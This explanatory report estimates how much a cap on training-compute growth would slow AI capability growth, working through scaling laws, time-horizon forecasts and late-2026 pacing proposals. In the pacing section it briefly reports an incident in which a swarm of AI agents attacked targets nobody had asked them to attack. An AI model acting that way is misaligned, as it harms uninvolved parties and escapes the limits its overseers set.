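# How much AI capability growth a cap on training-compute growth would permit

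## What a compute growth cap limits, and the steps from compute to capability

A compute growth cap limits the factor by which the computation used to train the largest artificial-intelligence models may grow each year. The largest models still get larger under such a cap, but more slowly. The case for a cap rests on the expectation that slower growth in computation would slow the growth of the models' abilities, giving governments, companies and safety researchers longer to deal with each generation. The size of that slowdown is hard to estimate because several steps lie between computation and ability, and people disagree about most of them.

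Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) that chips carry out to train a model. It is the product of four numbers: how many chips run, how many operations each can do per second, what share of that speed they reach in practice, and how many seconds the run lasts. In an example from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform around 10²⁴ FLOP if they run for two months at 30 per cent of full speed. A cap on training compute limits this total, and only for the largest models. It does not limit the compute used to answer customers' requests or run small experiments, or the number of chips a company may own.

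Growth this large is easiest to follow in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Growth by a factor of g each year equals log₁₀ g OOM a year, and the doubling time in years is log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g. If g = 1.58, growth is 0.2 OOM a year and the doubling time is 0.301 ÷ 0.2 years, or about 18 months.

### The rule of 0.2 OOM a year

The first cap of this kind to come with year-by-year numbers seems to be a post of 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 to 2050, a figure that the researcher Jaime Sevilla had suggested. The model was the 2°C target in climate policy: one number that people with different motives and different policies could share. For that reason the post deliberately offered neither a justification nor a means of enforcement.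 Its rule for the largest model in any year is

log₁₀(training FLOP) < 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

which permits 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 4 × 10²⁵ in 2030, a hundredfold rise every decade. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, a rate the post took from Epoch AI's data. Ten years at that rate would multiply the largest run by 100,000, and the rule would spread the same increase over 25 years. The slower rate had a precedent, since machine-learning systems grew by about 0.2 OOM a year before AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012 that set off the boom in deep learning.

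A ceiling depends on its starting point as well as its growth rate. The post chose 1 January 2022 because a ceiling set on the day of negotiation would reward anyone who wanted a looser limit for stalling. On its figures, training runs grow by 0.5 OOM a year and the ceiling by 0.2, so each year of delay would then raise the ceiling for every later year by 0.3 OOM, which is a doubling. With the 2022 start, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, was about 18 times above that year's limit and would have had to wait until 2029. A commenter objected that adoption was much less likely because every developer without a GPT-4 would have to accept second-class standing until then.

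The post also left open what to count. It suggested an "effective training footprint", which includes the operations spent on a model and on any earlier model it builds on. If a new method divides the operations needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses the method is multiplied by that factor. This adjustment makes the rule much stricter. The footprint may grow 1.58-fold a year, so if methods improved twofold every year, raw operations would have to shrink by about a fifth each year (1.58 ÷ 2 = 0.79). But the post compared GPT-4's raw operations with the limit, without the adjustment, and on that reading the rule caps physical compute.

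Several commenters worried about a compute overhang, the gap between the hardware that exists and the hardware anyone may use in one run. If the gap is wide, a developer who breaks the rule can get far ahead quickly. One commenter wanted a limit slightly above Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and another replied that doubling every 18 months already met that test. But Moore's law is a poor guide to the gap, because companies also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 2.2 times in a year, from roughly $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The overhang would widen under a cap that rises 1.58 times a year, because the stock is growing faster than that even before counting improvements in compute per dollar.

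### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI more recently estimated that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable ones, grows by a factor of about 5 a year, or 0.7 OOM. There appears to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate has held.

| What grows | Factor a year | OOM a year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
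|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | 1.41 | 0.15 | 24 months | 6 times |
| Ceiling in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | 1.58 | 0.20 | 18 months | 10 times |
| Largest training runs, as the same post gave them in 2023 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 7 months | 316 times |
| Largest training runs, later figure from Epoch AI | 5 | 0.70 | 5 months | 3,125 times |

There are reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow even without a cap. In the same analysis, which uses data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI thought that companies could keep up the fivefold annual pace for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Once that share stops rising, training runs can grow little faster than the stock of compute. Expanding the stock also takes longer as it grows. Epoch AI estimates that each further tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and deploying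 the model, because companies must first build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. A slowdown would make a cap much less restrictive relative to growth without one. If growth without a cap fell to 3 times a year, training compute would multiply by 243 over five years instead of 3,125.

With that caution, the example cap limits growth in physical training compute to a factor of 1.58 a year. Without the cap, compute would grow fivefold a year from the same starting model. Under the cap, the largest training run grows tenfold in five years. Without it, tenfold growth takes about 17 months, and after five years the largest run is about 300 times the size the cap would permit.

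### From permitted compute to risk

Turning that factor of 300 into a statement about danger takes a chain of steps:

permitted compute → effective compute → loss → capability → risk

The cap sets permitted compute, the most operations a developer may spend on training one model. What the operations achieve depends on the methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, and effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If a new method reaches the base year's result with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes a sum:

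OOM of effective compute a year = OOM of physical compute a year + OOM of algorithmic efficiency a year

A cap on physical compute does not directly limit algorithmic efficiency, but it may still slow gains in it. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and Epoch AI expects slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments.

Increasing effective compute lowers a language model's loss. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss, or log-perplexity, measures its average prediction error. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text or code. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and raising that probability to one in three would lower the loss to ln 3, about 1.10.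 Researchers predict how far loss falls as compute rises using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

Loss is an average over every kind of text, and gives little direct information about whether a model can repair a program or break into a network. Capability means performance at tasks like these, and two measures of it matter here. The time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, and can compare models that took different sets of tests. If one model solves nearly all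 of an easy mathematics test and a tenth of a hard one, and another takes only the hard test and solves half of it, the index can place both on one scale, with the second model higher.

Time horizons have tended to grow by repeated doubling, so their growth rate is measured in doublings a year, whereas the ECI's is measured in points a year. Either measure can be used to calculate the relative pace, which is the rate of capability growth under the cap divided by the rate without it. If time horizons doubled three times a year without a cap and once a year under it, the relative pace would be one third.

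Risk, the probability and scale of serious harm, is the hardest of the five to measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) treats the pace of AI progress as an imperfect proxy for it. The paper argues that extra time is worth more late in AI development, when systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research, and it criticizes fixed limits on companies' use of compute because they gain most of their time early. Much the same criticism applies to a cap with the same growth factor every year.

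### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He called for outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress across companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

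Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), he wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he names no values for the thresholds. He apparently does not propose a cap on compute. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop the next one. Anthropic's own trial version lasts 14 days, which Häggström dismissed as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

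Other proposals set limits at different points on the chain from compute to capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) favours capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure that Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) had put forward days earlier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making its models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. Under that cap, a company could still use its whole 15 per cent on one enormous training run.

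One argument against capping training compute is that better methods can raise capability without more compute. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* had made a similar point in 2023 and proposed capping yearly improvement on a basket of benchmarks, but noted that developers would respond by moving into areas the basket did not cover. Compute, however, is easy to count. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts pacing schemes into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. A cap on training-compute growth is an input limit, though its supporters hope it will work as a speed limit. Leicht finds that input limits are popular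 because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game.

### Four views of what a cap would do

Whether that hope is sound depends on how much of the restraint on compute survives the later steps of the chain. There are four main views:

1. Capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth, because each equal multiple of compute adds an equal increment of capability.
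2. Better algorithms keep capability rising under the cap, because effective compute can grow quickly while physical compute grows slowly.
3. Returns to compute diminish, so the very large runs that a cap rules out would have added little, and restraint costs little capability.
4. New abilities appear at particular levels of loss, so a cap postpones the day when models reach such a level but does not make the jump any smaller when it comes.

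## How training loss falls as compute grows

All four views accept the step from compute to loss, and differ over what comes before and after it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first systematic scaling laws for language models. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or compute, provided the other inputs were not in short supply. For compute, the curve was

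loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

where C is training compute. This is a power law: multiplying compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, of the loss, which is a fall of 11 per cent. The formula has no floor, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before then, but saw no sign of it in their data.

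### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. Their formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model they built to test it. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

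E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because the preceding text does not always determine the next word. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69). A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

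For a given amount of training compute C, a model with more parameters (N) must train on fewer tokens (D), because C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four, for a total of six.

Model size and data have to grow together because increasing one does not reduce the loss term for the other. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25 in the formula. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would still have a data term of 0.25. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher to train a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and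 0.16, so the reducible loss falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing model size and data about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Their work led to the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

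### From two inputs to one exponent

A cap limits C, so the useful quantity is the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given C. This loss follows from the Chinchilla law in four steps.

1. Fix the compute. Since C = 6ND, choosing the model size also settles the data: D = C/(6N).
2. Find the best split. Making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the size term by about a per cent of itself, but takes away 1 per cent of the data, which raises the data term by about b per cent of itself. At the best split the gain and the cost are equal: a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
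3. Solve for N and D. The condition in step 2 means that N^a stays proportional to D^b. Combined with ND = C/6, this gives N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)).
4. Put these back into the two terms. A/N^a becomes proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), and so does B/D^b. Their sum therefore falls at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* disputes these constants, but the derivation doesn't depend on their exact values.

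The exponent of 0.154 applies only to the loss above the floor, the part that cannot be removed, while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050 applies to the whole loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published exponents and found that nearly every fit without a floor gives about 0.05, including one to Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. In its own experiments, adding a floor raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and fitted the results much more closely. Including a floor makes little difference at small scales. With the Chinchilla constants, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP cuts the total loss by 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent from Kaplan and colleagues' fit. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ cuts it by only 2.5 per cent, because by then most of the remaining loss is floor.

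### The loss permitted under the example cap

Multiplying compute by m multiplies the reducible loss by m^(−0.154), so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent. Uncapped compute growth of 5 times a year cuts it by about 22 per cent a year, and capped growth of 1.58 times a year cuts it by about 7 per cent. Halving the reducible loss requires about 90 times as much compute, which takes just under three years to reach without the cap and almost ten with it.

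Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.13. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes a thousand times as many additional operations and lowers it by 0.05.

For a developer who starts with a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, always uses the best split and makes no improvement in methods, the constants give this path:

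| Year | Compute under the cap (FLOP) | Reducible loss under the cap | Compute without the cap (FLOP) | Reducible loss without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.155 |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.145 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.121 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.135 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.095 |
| 3 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.126 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.074 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.117 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.058 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 0.045 |

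After five years the total loss is 1.80 under the cap and 1.74 without it. The capped model assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 16.5 per cent, compared with 17.6 per cent for the uncapped model. This difference is small given that the uncapped model uses 300 times as much compute, but a small difference in average prediction may still accompany a large difference in what a model can do.

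Training methods also affect loss. Changing from Gopher's split of compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's removed 19 per cent of the reducible loss with almost no extra compute, about as much as three years of compute growth under the cap would remove.

### Whether the law holds for current training methods

The Chinchilla experiments are more than four years old, and developers have since changed their optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), data and architectures. Later work mostly supports the general shape of the law, but there is less agreement on the exponent.

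Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper were ambiguous, with possible readings differing by up to 15 per cent. Refitting the law under three readings barely changed the constants and left the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted 245 of the original data points and obtained a compute exponent of 0.178. More flexible curves fitted the points better but implied similar scaling with compute. For programming code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 training runs and found a = 0.49 and b = 0.30, which combine to give a compute exponent of 0.185.

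The largest revision comes from Meta. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, objected that adding the two terms treats model size and data as independent, so that extra data would help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Their measurements showed otherwise: increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They kept the two terms but raised their sum to a power k:

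loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. Raising the sum to a power doesn't move its minimum, so the best split follows from the same condition as before, and the compute exponent becomes k × ab/(a+b). They fitted the new form to 134 runs of their own, which gave k = 0.31, and to 404 runs from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which gave k = 0.41. The average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on the largest runs they had held back from their own set, but hardly changed on the other set. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, k was close enough to 1 that the new form had no real advantage.

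| Fit | Compute exponent | Removed by 10 times the compute | Removed in a year at 5 times | Removed in a year at 1.58 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 22% | 7% |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 0.178 | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.185 | 35% | 26% | 8% |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* | 0.120 | 24% | 18% | 5% |
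| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k = 1 | 0.162 | 31% | 23% | 7% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k = 0.31 | 0.105 | 21% | 16% | 5% |
| Videau and colleagues, runs from *Predictable Scale*, k = 1 | 0.127 | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| Videau and colleagues, runs from *Predictable Scale*, k = 0.41 | 0.072 | 15% | 11% | 3% |

The percentages, including the 7 per cent a year under the cap, are shares of the reducible loss. Nobody has established how large that is, and the fits disagree about it. When k is free to vary, the floor drops from 1.75 to 1.14 on Videau and colleagues' own runs and from 0.45 to almost zero on the other set. A lower exponent then applies to a larger reducible loss, so the two forms predict similar total losses over the range of the experiments. Videau and colleagues warn against reading the near-zero figure as evidence that no floor exists, since none of their runs came close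 enough to it to tell.

Better methods may also change the exponent itself. Researchers have generally assumed that a new architecture divides the compute needed for a given loss by the same factor at every scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found an exception. They used a recent optimiser, Muon, and tuned each architecture separately on runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The loss again followed a power law above a floor. To match a design that gains layers partway through training, a standard model needed 1.30 times as much compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. A run at eight times the largest fitted compute reached a slightly lower loss than the curve had predicted.

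An advantage that widens at this rate implies an exponent about 4 per cent larger. Under the example cap, this would make little difference in one year: the reducible loss would fall by 7.1 per cent instead of 6.8. The difference grows over larger ranges of compute, and Chen and colleagues project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run.

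### What the law leaves out

The Chinchilla law accounts for the number of training tokens but not their quality. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data were of high quality. The law also assumes fresh text, because nearly all their runs made less than one pass through the data. That assumption is easier to satisfy under a cap. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6 trillion tokens. After five years, the capped run would need 18 trillion and the uncapped run about 320 trillion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for the world's total stock of text. Unless repeated or synthetic text works as well as new text, the law's later uncapped losses are too low, and the cap would raise loss by less than the law predicts.

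Developers also depart from the best split on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they train some models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model costs less to run after training. Such a model has a higher loss than the best split would have reached with the same training compute.

A larger omission is that the established scaling laws describe only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this point and cites estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Under the example cap, training compute would take three and a half to six and a half years to grow that much. According to the paper, fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining,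 so a limit on total training compute would do little to restrict it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, follows a curve of a different kind. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fitted the share of tasks solved more reliably than a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives such a curve as

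R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

where R is the success rate, R₀ its starting value, R_max its ceiling, C_mid the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and s the steepness. With s = 1, going from C_mid to ten times C_mid raises the gain from 50 to 91 per cent of what is possible, and the next tenfold increase adds only 8 points. A given multiple of compute can therefore be worth a great deal or very little, depending on how far along the curve the developer already is. Since most runs stop well before the plateau, the same paper also tests a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both forms predicted average results well up to about twice the compute used for fitting, with larger errors on coding and planning.

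Finally, a model can use more compute when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, which can improve their results without changing training loss. Caputo argues that companies' turn to this method weakens rules based on the scale of pretraining. The example cap has the same weakness because it doesn't limit the compute a model uses to answer.

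## First view: capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth

The view that capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth starts from two trends. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the 50 per cent time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The compute behind those models also grew exponentially over the same years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the strongest case that compute drove the growth in time horizon. They conclude that halving the growth rate of a company's research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

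Growth rates here are still logarithmic, so halving growth of 5 times a year (0.7 OOM) gives 2.2 times a year (0.35 OOM), not 2.5.

### How the model works

The model links the time horizon Y to training compute C, algorithmic efficiency A, and experimental compute E, which a company uses to look for better methods. The result follows in four steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute: Y = F(AC). At this stage F can be any smooth function.
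2. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives: growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A). Here γ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent.
3. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to a standard economic model of research: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up discovery more. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the one before. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
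4. If experimental compute grows steadily, this growth rate settles down. Whenever methods improve too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows; whenever they improve too slowly, the reverse happens. The rate is stable when both grow equally fast, so growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Substituting the fourth step into the second gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. The equation then simplifies to

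growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

In this model, compute therefore raises capability both through larger training runs and through the experiments that produce better methods. The pace of all algorithmic progress depends on growth in experimental compute. If that compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by ever smaller percentages.

Growth would take time to reach the steady state. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap to the steady state closes within months while compute is growing as fast as it has been, and somewhat more slowly after a slowdown. They ignore the delay between buying chips and releasing a model. So in the first months of a cap, the time horizon would grow faster than the formula implies, because researchers would still be benefiting from the faster growth in experiments before the cap.

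### Why F has to be a power law

The last equation gives strict proportionality only if γ stays the same as models improve. This requires F to be a power law, Y = constant × (AC)^γ, in which every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If F flattened out, γ would fall as effective compute rose, and growth in the time horizon would slow even without a cap.

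Whitfill and colleagues infer the power law from historical data. They used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate the company's research compute from 2018 to 2025, and found that it grew at a roughly constant rate. The time horizon of OpenAI's models did too. Because both grew steadily over several orders of magnitude, the γ relating them cannot have changed much.

This inference depends on the model being right. Compute growth never slowed for long in those years, so nobody has observed how the time horizon changes when compute growth slows. Anything else that grew exponentially over the period, such as spending on staff, would fit the trend about as well. The claim that compute is the cause comes from the first and third steps, which are assumptions.

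*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason to expect a power law. If a model must get each of T tokens right to answer a question, and its errors are independent, its chance of success is about e^(−LT), where L is the reducible loss. That chance is 50 per cent when T = ln 2 ÷ L, so halving the reducible loss doubles the length of answer the model can get right half the time. Since the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, that length rises as a power of compute.

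The argument gives the right kind of curve but the wrong numbers. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute would multiply the time horizon by only 1.4, half the factor of 2.8 that Whitfill and colleagues measured. The argument also implies that the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about a third of the one at 50 per cent, whereas Kwa and colleagues found roughly a fifth. Real tasks evidently do not consist of equally difficult, independent steps.

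### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If F is a power law and methods stay the same, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Successive frontier models differ in methods as well as size, so Whitfill and colleagues looked instead at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families from 2024 whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods.

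They ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. The inference method, from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), finds the time horizon that would produce a model's actual score if success fell off with task length at a typical rate. METR warns that the errors can be large when the time horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, which is hard to avoid in a family whose models differ so widely in size.

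The test had 30 data points, spread over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope, which explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation. However, the points levelled off at the top, which would mean that the largest models gained less from extra compute than a power law predicts.

Part of the levelling may come from how Meta trained the models. It used the same body of text for the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so the balance between model size and data changed from one model to the next. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to work out each model's loss and replaced its actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. The R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the time horizon takes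 about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

A curve that allows γ to fall as compute rises fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972. The three authors call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families and shows some bending. The test also covers only part of the theory, because it checks whether γ is constant but not whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

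The slope passes a rough check against the historical trend. With an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which the paper takes from earlier work on OpenAI, the model predicts that the time horizon should grow 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9, times as fast as research compute. In OpenAI's record, the two grew at nearly the same rate. The slope also implies that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to an earlier estimate by other methods, but this check is less informative because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

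### The forecast for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to a slowdown that would occur without anyone imposing it. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the final year's rate. They also assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, after which its growth slows.

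The model projects that the first AI with a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80 per cent time horizon starts lower, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

The delays are even longer if γ is allowed to fall. AI then reaches a one-week time horizon seven years late instead of two, because each doubling takes more compute than the last and more of that compute must come after the slowdown. The main forecast therefore understates the delay if returns diminish and overstates it if they increase.

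Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this includes compute for serving customers. But Epoch AI also notes that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that continued scaling would need a faster build-out, which would require dramatic economic changes.

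### A cap on all research compute

Suppose the limit in the example cap applied to experiments as well as training, so that both grew by 0.2 OOM a year instead of 0.7. The multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) is the same in both cases and cancels out:

relative pace = 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29

A time horizon that doubled every 7 months would now double about every 24 months. Over five years it would grow 5.5-fold instead of 380-fold.

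Estimates of the current doubling time differ, but the cap would make any of them about three and a half times longer, so the relative pace does not depend on the figure of 7 months. It also does not depend on getting the level of the time horizon right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its task lengths probably overestimate how long experts need, because the people timed knew less about each task than professionals do in their daily work. An overestimate by a constant factor would not affect growth rates.

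The cap adds about 17 months to each doubling, so the delay to a milestone depends on how many doublings remain. A working month is roughly 166 hours, so a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours is four doublings away from one-month tasks. Those doublings take 28 months without the cap and 98 months with it, a delay of almost six years. To complete one-month tasks with 80 per cent reliability, the same model needs about 2.3 doublings beyond those four, and the delay is more than nine years.

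### A cap on training runs alone

The caps proposed so far mostly limit the size of a single training run, which leaves experiments free to grow. C then grows by 0.2 OOM a year while E keeps growing by 0.7. The simplified equation no longer applies, because training and experiments do not keep constant shares of the total, but the longer one does. With λ/β at 0.95,

relative pace = (0.2 + 0.95 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.865 ÷ 1.365 ≈ 0.63

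The time horizon now doubles about every 11 months and grows 43-fold in five years. The example cap is of this kind, so on this model it would slow capability growth by a little over a third, compared with 71 per cent if all research compute were capped.

The distinction matters because the training runs that produce released models use only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending in stock-market filings. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the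 final runs' share of computing operations may be somewhat larger than their share of spending.

Training and research compute can also move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regulator who looked only at the largest training run would have seen compute fall in a year when research compute was growing quickly.

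Looking only at total research compute would instead understate the slowdown. If training is a tenth of research compute and only training is capped, the total at first grows by about 0.65 OOM a year rather than 0.7. Applying the rule of proportionality to that total would predict a slowdown of only 7 per cent, whereas the longer equation gives 37 per cent.

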